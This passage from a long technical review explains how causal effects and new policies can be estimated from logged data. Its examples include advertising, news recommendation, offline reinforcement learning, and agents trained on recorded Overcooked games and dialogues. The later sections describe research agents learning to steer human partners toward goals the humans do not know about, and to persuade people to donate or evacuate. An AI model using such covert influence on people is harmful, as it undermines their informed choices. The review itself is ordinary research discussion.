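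The researchers set the control groups aside and tried to estimate the effects by comparing users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not. They had more than 5,000 variables for adjusting the comparison, including age, number of friends, interests, up to a month of earlier purchases or visits to the advertiser's site, and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They used propensity scores and double machine learning, both with deep neural networks.

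The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which an advertisement raised the share of its viewers who took some action.

| Action | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

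Most of the errors were overestimates, but for some campaigns double machine learning implied that the advertisement had put buyers off. For final steps, its median error in either direction was 57 percentage points, about eleven times the median effect. An earlier study by Gordon and others (2019) covered only 15 trials and used older methods, which, according to Bytepawn's *Paper review*, a post on a data science blog, often missed the true effect by a factor of three or more.

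Adjustment usually improved on a raw comparison. Double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias in a fifth to two fifths of cases, depending on the type of action, but an advertiser without a trial could not have told which cases these were. Gordon and colleagues looked for types of campaign in which the methods were reliable. They found smaller errors when the advertisement was aimed mainly at new customers, but the average error was still high for those campaigns.

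Gordon and colleagues blame the data rather than the models. Whenever a user opens Facebook, an auction decides which advertisement to show, based partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on a new prediction of whether this user will act. As a result, people who see a shoe advertisement were often already about to buy shoes. To correct for this selection, an analyst would need the information the system used at each auction, which Facebook does not usually keep because storing it would be expensive. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system, kept the details of each bid and recovered the effect that a trial had found. So records can be sufficient if they include the information the decision-maker had at the time, but political archives seldom include it, at least until long after the event.

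### Two cases where records did better

Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy had much more success with Facebook data in *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*. They studied how much more likely people are to share a web link after seeing that a friend has shared it. Friends have similar tastes, so many people would have shared the same link anyway. An experiment that hid some friends' links at random gave the true effect, and a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen a friend's link overstated it by 320%.

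Adjusting for demographic traits barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for how often people had previously shared links from the same website removed 91% of it, and a model that adjusted for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. The remaining error was less than a tenth of the effect and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result probably differs from the advertising results because the hidden factor is more stable. People who like a newspaper share its articles month after month, so their past behaviour reveals the taste that would otherwise distort the comparison. A decision to buy a sofa this week is much harder to detect in last month's data. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their result is less encouraging for rare or new behaviours, which have no history to adjust for.

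A newer test comes from Microsoft, which had added a Windows feature that users could turn on themselves. Some months later, in December 2022, the company turned it on for a random subset of a similar group of devices whose users had not turned it on. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) used the volunteers to estimate the feature's effect, then checked the estimate against the experiment. About 4.5% of the devices in the observational sample had the feature, mostly because their owners used them more and were more willing to try new things.

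Young and Dillon measured two outcomes, whose exact nature Microsoft keeps secret. Careful adjustment removed all the bias for a general measure of performance, but nothing they tried came close to removing the bias for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. Using their best methods, they estimated that the feature reduced the probability of that outcome by 54%, when the true reduction was 43%. The estimate was in the right direction but about a quarter too large, which might be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the feature works.

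Both estimates used the same devices, the same feature and the same recorded traits, so success with one outcome was no evidence of success with the other. A standard sensitivity analysis was also little help. It correctly showed that no plausible hidden factor could reduce the estimated effect to zero, but the estimate could still be far off. A better warning was that the recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in the targeted outcome. The dataset contained no earlier measurements of either outcome, the kind of information that had helped most with job training.

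The choice of method mattered too. Machine-learning models have settings that control how closely they fit the data. Young and Dillon found that unless these settings were tuned to the sample, the estimates could be as biased as a raw comparison.

### Carrying a correction over to a new action

Where both trials and records exist, a researcher can measure the bias and subtract it, much as the selection correction estimator did for class sizes. An AI could then apply the same correction to untested actions if the bias is similar.

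*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, by Wu, Salazar, Green (of the phone study) and colleagues (2026), works out what this requires. Suppose that fifty sets of records put the effect of a phone call at 3 points on average. Calls may add 3 points, or they may add nothing and the average bias may be 3 points. Fifty more sets would not show which is true. An analyst who assumes that the biases cancel out can learn from the records, but usually has no grounds for the assumption. An analyst who tries to estimate the average bias from the same records gets the experimental estimate again, with a narrower margin of error that is not justified.

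They propose using something like a placebo test to measure the bias as well as detect it. With enough records of actions known to have no effect, the analyst can estimate the average bias, which can be subtracted, and its spread, which is b. This does not necessarily require a new trial, since a phone call, for example, cannot change whether someone voted the year before.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial near Atlanta, in which a water company sent households a letter comparing their water use with other people's. The full trial gave an effect of −0.48. A hundredth of the data gave −1.40, with a margin of error from −4.89 to 2.08. They then made 99 biased datasets from the rest of the data, and another 99 in which an imaginary letter had no effect. The combined estimate was −0.58, with a margin of error from −0.90 to −0.27. But they used the same rule to select households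 for the real and the imaginary letters, which guaranteed that the two biases would match, so the test shows that the calculation works when this main assumption is true.

The phone study is a harder test of that assumption. For the company that reached more people, matching estimated an effect of 1.4 points and the experiment found 0.2, so matching overstated the effect by 1.2 points. Subtracting this bias from the matched estimate for the other company gives an effect of 3.5 points, but the experiment found 0.6. Using the second company's bias to correct the first company's estimate would imply that the first company's calls lowered turnout by 2.7 points. The experimental estimates have standard errors of 0.6 and 0.9 points, so chance may account for part of the discrepancy. Still, the correction seems to have failed, although both companies read the same script to voters in the same states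 before the same election.

A correction can do better when it draws on many trials and adapts to each case. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 advertising trials at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The model predicts how many extra purchases or other actions a campaign produced per dollar. One input was the number of people who bought something within a week of clicking on the advertisement. Advertisers often treat that number as the effect, although it includes people who would have bought anyway. On average it overstated the effect by a factor of 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel, so a fixed correction from e-commerce would still leave travel estimates two thirds too high.

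The model's predictions explained 88% of the variation between campaigns (an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average). The raw count of purchases after a click had an R² of 0.19. The researchers then tested the model on unfamiliar kinds of campaign.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in the training data | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
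| By advertisers new to the model | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Run in 2020, after training on 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| For travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| By small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The figures for small advertisers are less certain because there were only 55 such campaigns. The other figures show that the corrections lose accuracy at different rates, and that the passage of a single year can reduce accuracy more than a change of advertiser can. All these campaigns were advertisements on one company's platforms, so a move to, say, diplomatic threats would be a much larger change.

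Crude estimates can still lead to good decisions. An advertiser who used the raw count to judge whether a campaign's effect on final steps such as purchases was above the median for its type would have reached a different answer from the trial in 19% of cases. With the model, this fell to about 12%. Someone choosing among familiar actions may need only a rough ranking, which records often provide.

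Planning a new action is harder, because most of the model's accuracy came from data that exist only after a campaign has run. Using only information available before launch, such as the budget and the intended audience, the model had an R² of 0.35, even though it was trained on about two thousand trials of similar campaigns. The full model did about as badly when trained on only 50 trials, with an R² of 0.37. A political strategist considering an untried method, as persuasion by chatbots was until recently, would have neither the data from after the campaign nor the trials of similar campaigns.

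## News recommendation: testing a new policy on old logs

When actions are chosen at random, the log is free of the hidden influences that distorted the phone and advertising estimates. Yahoo had such a log in 2009 because its front page showed some visitors randomly chosen news articles. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used it to test whether a company can evaluate a new rule for choosing articles without running it, in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*.

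### The Yahoo front page

The most prominent panel on the page featured one article from a pool of about 20, which human editors refreshed every hour. Yahoo wanted to feature the article each visitor was most likely to click. But for one group of visitors it chose the article at random, and between 1 and 10 November 2009 this group produced a log of about 40 million events. The log records what Yahoo knew about each visitor, which article it showed them and whether they clicked on it.

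To score a new rule, Li and colleagues replayed the log. For each visit in turn, they checked which article the new rule would have picked, and kept the visit only if the visitor had seen that article. Because the articles had been shown at random, the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits, and the share of clicks among them is an unbiased estimate of the new rule's click rate. With 20 articles, only about one visit in 20 is kept. The method also works for rules that learn from clicks as they go, since such a rule can update itself on the kept visits.

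During the same ten days, Yahoo served another group of visitors with a rule that estimated every article's click rate every five minutes and featured the article with the highest estimate. After one correction, the replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole. Visitors under the live rule often saw the same article several times in a row, which may have made them less likely to click on it. A log of one-off random displays does not show how people react to such repetition, so the researchers counted consecutive views of an article as a single view.

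Li and colleagues also compared three learning rules. The first featured the article most popular with all visitors, the second the one most popular with the visitor's age and gender group, and the third the one chosen by a personalised prediction. The live click rates were affected by business rules missing from the log, such as an order to feature a certain article for a certain time. The researchers therefore divided each rule's replayed click rate by its live one and checked whether this ratio changed by the same amount for different rules from day to day. If it did, a line fitted to one rule's daily ratios against another's would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for the first and second rules, over 16 days, and 1.113 for the first and third, over 18 days. The daily ratios typically differed from these lines by 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. So replay could probably not be trusted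 to rank two rules whose click rates differ by only a few per cent, but it would identify a much better rule.

Replay can also be used to tune algorithms without exposing visitors to settings that do badly. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), which first described the method, used 4.7 million events from one day to choose the settings of several algorithms, and then compared the algorithms on about 36 million events from a later week.

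Some policies are harder to score because they depend on early luck. Li and colleagues imagine a policy that picks one of two articles based on who the first visitor is, then shows only that article from then on. If everybody clicks on one article and nobody clicks on the other, any single replay will give a click rate of either 100% or 0%, although the average is 50%. A longer log does not help, so the analyst has to repeat the replay many times with different first visitors.

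### Importance weighting

Simple replay requires the old policy to have picked every option equally often. Importance weighting removes this requirement. Suppose the old policy shows headline B to 10% of visitors, at random, and the new one would always show it. Of 1,000 visits, 100 saw B and 8 of those visitors clicked. Each of the 100 visits stands for ten, so the estimate is 80 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 8%. In general:

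estimated value = (1/n) × the sum over all records of r × π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

Here n is the number of records, r is the outcome, a is the action and x is the information the policy had about the person. The target policy would take that action with probability π(a | x), and the behaviour policy took it with probability μ(a | x). A visit in which the person was shown B has weight 1/0.1, or 10, and every other visit has weight zero.

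Because the estimate relies on only 100 visits, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 1,000 visitors had seen B. If the old policy never showed B, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Jiang and Xie (2025) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that companies using this method for single decisions often add a little random choice to their systems so that the logs will be useful later.

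An analyst could instead fit a model that predicts clicks from the visitor and the headline, and average its predictions for the new policy. This uses every record and gives a steadier estimate, but any error in the model goes straight into the result. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct it:

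estimated value = the average over all records of [prediction for the new policy's action + (r − prediction) / μ(a | x)]

The second term counts only when the recorded action matches the one the new policy would have taken. Suppose the model predicts that 6% of visitors will click on B, which would mean 6 clicks in the 100 visits where B was shown, but there were 8. The two extra clicks count ten times each, which adds 20 clicks per 1,000 visits and raises the estimate from 6% to 8%.

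Suppose the log wrongly records that the old policy showed B to 20% of visitors. Each visitor who saw B then counts only five times, so importance weighting gives 4%, while the doubly robust estimate is 7%. That estimate is still off by one point, which is the model's error (two points) multiplied by the relative error in the probabilities (one half). If either of those errors were zero, the estimate's error would be zero too, which is why the method is called doubly robust. Dudík and colleagues tested it on nine public datasets that they had turned into logs of random decisions. The model alone was badly biased. Importance weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust method was less noisy. Double machine learning, which Chetty and colleagues applied to tax records, uses the same idea.

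### Plans with several steps

A political strategy is usually a sequence of actions, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the old policy had a 10% chance of taking the planned action at each step, a five-step plan would match one record in 100,000. A log of a million people would contain about ten matches, each with a weight of 100,000.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the general rule that if the steps are alike and independent, and the average squared weight for one step is m, the average for T steps is m to the power T. The variance of the estimate therefore grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose the old policy chose between two options with equal probability at every step. A plan that always takes the first option has an m of 2, so the average squared weight is about a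 million after 20 steps. A plan that raises the first option's probability from 50% to 55% has an m of 1.01, so the average is only 1.22 after 20 steps. Logs are thus much better for evaluating small changes to a routine than for evaluating a new strategy. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes a line of research that works within this limit by estimating only the effects of policies close to the existing one.

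The noise can also be hard to detect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates the exact variance of the weights in a small test problem, which is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. When the survey instead estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated episodes, the figure for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, because episodes with enormous weights are so rare that the sample missed them. An analyst with that sample might think the estimate was fairly precise.

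A small trial can have too little data to settle even two successive treatment decisions. The same survey describes an analysis by Laber and others (2014) of a trial involving 138 children with ADHD. The trial randomly assigned each child to medication or behavioural therapy. Children who did not respond were randomly assigned again, either to more of the same treatment or to both treatments together. The analysis produced a rule for both decisions, but the data clearly supported only the part that recommended combining the treatments for children who had not kept to the first one.

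Doubly robust estimators exist for sequences too, with a correction at every step. A good model reduces the noise, but the weights still multiply.

### Weighting states instead of histories

Suppose a website sends each of 10,000 readers ten messages, tossing a coin each time to choose between a friendly tone and an urgent one. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so only about ten readers will have received any particular one. But perhaps a reader's response depends only on the tone of the latest message and on whether the reader is currently interested or bored. Then there are only four combinations at each step, and the log may contain thousands of examples of each. To evaluate a new plan, an analyst can work out how many readers would be interested at each step under that plan and weight the records accordingly, so even a reader who received nine urgent messages and one friendly one can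 help to evaluate an all-friendly plan.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an estimator that weights states in this way, for processes that run indefinitely. For plans of fixed length, *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) proved that with enough data the mean squared error need only grow with the square of the number of steps. A plan twice as long then needs about four times as many records for the same accuracy. If whole histories are weighted instead, doubling the plan's length squares the number of records needed, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion.

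This requires the assumption, known as the Markov property, that the recorded state includes everything in the past that affects the future. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that without this assumption, exponential growth is unavoidable unless the new policy becomes more and more like the old one. An analyst can always make the assumption true by treating the whole history as the state, but each state is then as rare as a history, so this doesn't help. A short list of traits may be enough to describe the reader of a website, but the state of a government would have to include its private promises, grudges and beliefs about its rivals.

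Other methods do not use weights. One works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action in each state, but *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these estimates can be badly biased where coverage is poor. Another learns a simulator from the log and runs the new policy in it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents built on language models. Li and colleagues had decided against a simulator for news because any mistake in it would bias the results.

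Benchmarks for long plans are only of limited help in predicting how well these methods would work on people. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, compares estimators on simulated robots over 768 steps and checks their estimates against each policy's true value, found by running the policy in the simulator. The data describe the robot's physical state almost completely, so the Markov property is much easier to satisfy than it would be in politics.

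Good coverage of states may not be enough either. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) proved this with an agent that walks down a corridor with two identical-looking lanes. Going straight at the first step puts the agent in one of the lanes, but the analyst does not know which. At each later step, the agent can go straight and stay in its lane, or go through a gate that moves it to a known lane. The lane affects only the reward at the end. The analyst wants to know how well an agent would do if it always went straight.

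In the log, the agent takes every action with a probability of at least one sixth at every step, and it is often in each lane. But each gate erases the effect of the first step, so only journeys without a gate are informative. About one in 22,000 journeys of 24 steps has no gate. To be right 90% of the time, the analyst needs 43 recorded journeys if each has 4 steps and 143,982 if each has 24. If the analyst could run the new policy live, seven journeys of any length would be enough.

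Jajoo chose this case to be difficult and does not present it as typical, but politics has similar problems. For example, a government may want to know whether a concession to a rival would bring benefits after ten years of restraint, but earlier governments nearly always changed course before they could find out.

### When the reasons for past choices are missing

Yahoo chose articles at random, so unrecorded reasons could not have influenced the choices in its logs. When such reasons do influence past choices, they can bias estimates of how well a new policy would perform. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that this bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a sequence.

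In a political version of their example, a rival government has a 50% chance of being secretly weak. A weak rival eventually gives in and a strong one never does, whether or not it is threatened. Each month, diplomats get some sense of the rival's condition, and their government makes a threat with probability two thirds if the rival is weak and one third if it is strong. In the records from one month, threats appear to succeed 67% of the time and silence 33%. Among rivals that received five threats in five months, the weak outnumber the strong by 32 to 1, so five threats in a row appear to succeed 97% of the time and five months of silence 3%. The true figure for both is 50%. Neither importance weighting nor a doubly robust estimator would correct these results.

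Sensitivity analysis can still give a range of possible results if the analyst assumes a maximum factor, Γ (gamma), by which hidden reasons can change the odds of an action. In the example, the odds of a threat are 2 to 1 when the rival is weak and 1 to 2 when the rival is strong, so Γ is 4.

This can work well if hidden reasons influence only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated patients with sepsis, whose doctors made up to five decisions but used unrecorded knowledge only in the first, about antibiotics. The true Γ was 5. The researchers' method could show that immediate antibiotics were better as long as the analyst assumed a Γ of no more than 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides the weights by Γ, could no longer show this at a Γ of 1.75. Beyond about ten steps, too few records resembled the new policy for either method to be of much use.

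When hidden factors influence every decision, how precisely old logs can be used to estimate a new policy's value depends heavily on how long those factors last. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives bounds for hidden factors that change independently from one period to the next, but finds that existing methods give extremely wide ranges when the factors persist. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the narrowest range for a policy's long-run value that the data and the assumed limit on hidden influence allow, though that range may still be wide. A rival's weakness or a leader's resolve can last for years, so political records probably involve persistent hidden factors, which are harder to handle.

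### Who did the randomising

A randomised log is the most reliable way for an agent that never intervenes to learn what its actions would do. Replay came much closer to live results than the estimates from Facebook's records did. But the agent can skip the experiment only because Yahoo had already run it on millions of people. Political records are rarely randomised, since ministers do not decide at random whether to make a threat.

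Chatbot conversations may become an exception. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and it can respond only to what is in its input. If the operator stores the full input, nothing the model responded to is missing from the log, even though nobody planned an experiment. The exact wording of a reply is too improbable to match between an old policy and a new one, but an analyst can group replies by approach. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this with a pilot log of 23 sessions, scoring the coach's choices of tool and style. It had to estimate the probabilities of the old choices. It also evaluated each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-term value.

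## Overcooked: learning to influence people from recorded games

Replaying a log can evaluate an existing policy, but offline reinforcement learning has to find a good policy from the records. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) used this method to train an agent on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked. The agent learned to steer a human partner towards better play without ever practising with a real or simulated partner.

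### The game and the recordings

Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three tomatoes or onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. At each step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Players can't talk, so they can influence each other only by moving around and moving objects.

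Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in each of two kitchens. People quickly find good strategies in such a simple game, so these recordings contained little variety. The researchers therefore added five games in which one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to the counters. The partner didn't know about the bonus, and the two often failed to coordinate.

They then rescored every recording under the rules by which the agent would play. These were the standard rules and a variant for each kitchen. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in the other, if it contained only tomatoes. The human partners in the test would not know about either bonus. Rescoring works because the recordings show who delivered which soup, so the same games can train an agent for a goal that none of the recorded players had.

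### Joining pieces of different games

The agent learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. It is the total number of points the pair can expect if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later points count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ (gamma), which was 0.99 in this study. For every recorded step in which action a in situation s brought a reward r and led to situation s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

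target = r + γ × the highest value of Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′

Each pass through the data carries the value of a delivery back to earlier steps, including steps from other games.

Suppose that in nine recordings a soup is ready and a plate happens to be next to the partner, who picks it up and delivers the soup ten steps later. The situation is then worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or 18.1 points. In a tenth recording, a player puts a plate there on purpose, but the partner ignores it and the pair score nothing. The situation's average value over all ten recordings is 16.3 points. The update therefore gives putting the plate down a value of 0.99 × 16.3, or 16.1 points, even though the pair scored nothing in the only recording where a player did it.

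An agent that imitated people would miss this. If it copied all the players, it would put plates down as rarely as they did, and if it copied only the highest-scoring games, it would probably never see the tenth game. Offline reinforcement learning can join parts of different recordings, which is called stitching, to arrive at a plan that nobody carried out.

### Actions that nobody took

The weak point of this update is that it takes the highest estimated value. Suppose each of the six actions in some situation is really worth 10 points, but the records contain only two of them. The neural network's estimates for those two will be close to 10. Its estimates for the other four have no data behind them and may be 3, 8, 12 and 17. These are right on average, but the update picks the 17 and uses it to update the estimate for the previous situation.

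An agent that could practise would try the action, earn 10 points and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an offline learner has no such opportunity. It is therefore drawn towards the actions it most overrates. Their remedy, which the Overcooked agent uses, is to choose the values that minimise

average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × [average of log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − average of Q(s, a)]

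The averages are over the recorded steps, and the sum Σ is over all the actions a′ available in the situation. The first term makes the values fit the data. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest values in each situation, whether or not anybody took those actions. The last term is subtracted, so minimising the whole expression raises the values of recorded actions. α (alpha) sets the strength of the penalty.

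If a recorded action has a value of 10 and the only alternative, which nobody took, has a value of 17, the expression in square brackets is 7.0. Lowering the unrecorded action's value to 8 reduces the expression to 0.13. The learner will then choose the recorded action unless the data contain strong evidence that the other is better.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the learner's estimate of how well its policy will do is very unlikely to be too high. The proof assumes that the recorded situation contains everything that matters and that the world will go on responding as it did in the data. But when two actions have the same estimated value, the penalty lowers the rarer one's value more, so a large α can suppress a useful move that few people made. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excessive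 pessimism by updating values from several consecutive recorded steps at once. Their tests used standard benchmark tasks rather than people.

LinkedIn has tested the penalty on its users. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent to decide whether to send each notification, using a week of logs in which an earlier system had made some of its decisions at random. The paper then compares two versions of the agent with LinkedIn's existing system in a randomised live test.

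| Change from the existing system | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Share of notifications clicked | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Visits to the site | no clear change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |

The version without the penalty sent more notifications, and people clicked on them less often, as one would expect from a learner that overestimated the value of sending them. LinkedIn gave the version with the penalty to all its users. The researchers had also scored six policies on old logs, applying importance weighting to one step at a time. These scores were systematically too high, but they tracked the live results well enough to help choose between policies.

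Ocejo, Wang and colleagues later found conservative Q-learning unstable and hard to reproduce at LinkedIn's scale (*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, 2025). They replaced it with a model that learns which actions tended to precede good results, then chooses the action associated with a good result. In a live test, it produced 0.72% more visits than the older agent. This model also learned from a week of partly random decisions affecting 2% of users, so both systems needed some experimenting on people, though much less than learning entirely by trial and error would have.

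### The test with human partners

Hong and colleagues recruited ten people to play with the Overcooked agent and with two imitators. One imitator copied all the recorded players, and the other copied only the ten highest-scoring games. The participants played 30 games of 400 steps with each of the three partners in each kitchen.

The agent trained by offline reinforcement learning had the highest average score in both kitchens, under both the standard and modified rules. Its lead was larger under the modified rules. The recorded players had not been trying to get a particular person to deliver the soup, so their play was a poor example to imitate.

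The researchers also asked whether the agent was changing its partner's behaviour or simply cooking better. In one game, the agent puts a plate on the counter near its partner and leaves to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner drops the onion they are carrying, takes the plate and serves the soup. According to Hong and colleagues, this way of influencing a partner did not appear in the training data. The example shows that the agent could influence a partner, but a count of how often partners responded would have been better evidence that influence accounted for the higher scores. The study also had only ten participants, too few to show much about how different kinds of people would react.

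### Following a partner's changing strategy

Passing a plate is useful whatever the partner has in mind, but other kinds of influence depend on the partner's intentions. For example, if only tomato soups earn a bonus, standing between a partner and the onions can help, but only while the partner is heading for them. The first agent could not do this well because it chose each move from the current state of the kitchen, with no memory of what its partner had been doing.

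For a second experiment, Hong and colleagues added a neural network that takes the last four states of the game and summarises the partner's apparent strategy in eight numbers. The network learns by predicting the partner's actions, so nobody has to label the strategies. The agent treats the eight numbers as part of the situation, and the value update and the penalty work as before.

The researchers recorded 20 more games in each of two new kitchens, where players could get in each other's way. They told one player that tomato soups counted double, and told the other only that there was something they didn't know. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence the other, so the recordings contained some successful influence, and the agent had to learn when to use it.

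The same ten people then played with the new agent. It scored much higher than an imitator and an agent without memory. It also did better than an agent that saw the same history but wasn't separately trained to predict its partner. In one game, it blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

### Why recordings were enough

This study shows, on a small scale, that an AI can learn strategy without experimenting on people. The agent got its partners to serve a goal they did not know about, without having practiced on any humans. Most of the assumptions that cause trouble elsewhere were easy to satisfy in this game.

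The recordings covered the game well because the kitchens were small, there were only six actions, and the first experiment had 30,000 recorded steps for each kitchen. Each game contains many attempts at making soup, so the learner saw many complete sequences from ingredients to delivery. The recordings also included the position of every player and object, so little was hidden except what the players were thinking. Elections provide far fewer complete examples, and much of what matters in them isn't recorded.

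Stability was easy too, because the partners wanted points and had no reason to resist help, even when the agent helped by blocking their way. But a rival who noticed that picking up plates helped the agent would stop doing it.

The variety of the data was probably just as important. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only build a strategy from behaviours people have already shown. The agent can put familiar moves in a new order, but it cannot learn how people respond to something nobody has done. The variety came from how the data were collected. In the first experiment, the secret bonus gave players a reason to leave things on counters regardless of what their partners were about to do, which is a little like assigning the action at random. In the second, informed players tried out ways of influencing their partners, so the recordings already included some experimentation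 on people, although the agent ran no live trials itself.

### When a partner has private information

In the plate example, suppose the nine partners who delivered the soup had put the plates there themselves because they were about to serve it. Their intention, which the recordings do not show, would be a confounder because it led to both the plate's position and the delivery. A plate that the agent put there would be worth much less than 16 points. The penalty in conservative Q-learning would not correct this overestimate, because the recordings contain plenty of plates in that position.

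The summary of the partner's strategy may reduce this problem. Someone who is about to serve soup has usually started walking towards it, so recent movements partly reveal the intention, just as past earnings partly reveal a worker's diligence. But a partner may know something that has not yet affected their behaviour.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) proposes another solution for two players who take turns and share a goal. It relies on an instrumental variable, something that influences an action but is unrelated to the confounder. For example, a lottery for places on a training course affects who attends but is unrelated to ambition, so differences in earnings between winners and losers reveal the effect of the course.

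Fu and colleagues use the previous move by the player with private information as the instrument. That move influences what the other player does next. If the private information is new at every turn, the move is also unrelated to the current private information. Unlike a lottery, this move may affect the outcome directly, as when a chatbot's answer pleases or annoys a customer. The method therefore needs further assumptions about how the private information affects the choice of action and the outcome.

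Under these assumptions, and if the data cover what the best policy would do, they prove that the learned policy approaches the best one as the data grow. A later version of the paper tests the method in a simulation. The assumption that private information is new at every turn seems the hardest to accept. It would fail even in a game of Overcooked if the hidden information were a secret bonus that lasted the whole game, and it usually fails in negotiations because a negotiator's lowest acceptable price tends to stay the same throughout.

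### From kitchens to conversations

Hong and colleagues suggested dialogue as a more realistic test for their approach. There are far more possible sentences than moves in a kitchen, so recordings cover a much smaller share of them. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), Hong, Lin and colleagues trained an agent to persuade people to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. They started with 1,017 conversations between people. Because few of these contained good persuasion, they had a language model look back over each conversation, suggest better replies and predict how the other person would have responded. They then applied offline reinforcement learning to both the real and the generated conversations.

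With simulated donors, the agent raised an average of $0.85, compared with $0.64 for the next best method. With 15 real people, it raised $0.57, compared with $0.52 and $0.51 for the two closest alternatives. Donations to the agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so a lead of five or six cents could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the larger gain in simulation to its greater share of unfriendly and sceptical donors, with whom the agent did especially well. Another possible explanation is that the imagined replies in the agent's training data also came from a language model, which could have made simulated donors easier for it to persuade.

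A newer study, *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), found a disagreement in the opposite direction. Its agent is designed to phone residents in the path of a wildfire and persuade them to leave, though the experiments used text conversations. At each turn, the agent chooses one of several persuasion styles, based on those of different human operators, and a language model writes the reply. The agent learned to choose through a form of offline reinforcement learning that avoids estimating values for actions missing from the data. The table shows how many conversations ended with the resident agreeing to leave.

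| Method | Simulated residents | People playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 |
| Language model with examples from past conversations | 21 of 27 | 35 of 54 |
| Learned choice of style | 17 of 27 | 44 of 54 |

The learned policy came last with simulated residents. It came first with people, but beat the plain language model by only two conversations. Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulated residents to behave more like the people in that test, and the learned policy came first with the revised residents, with a success rate of 92%. This only weakly confirms the human result, because the revision was based on the same test. The people were also only playing a role, so they lost nothing by agreeing to leave.

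Human operators in an earlier study with four of the same characters persuaded 68 of 76 residents (89%), while the three automated methods together persuaded 56 of 78 (72%). The comparison is rough because experimenters played the residents in the earlier study, using prerecorded lines. The gap was large for characters such as a van driver who was stranded with elderly passengers and needed the operator to arrange a vehicle. Human operators succeeded with the driver 93% of the time, and the automated methods 50%. The language models often produced plausible sentences without making a concrete commitment.

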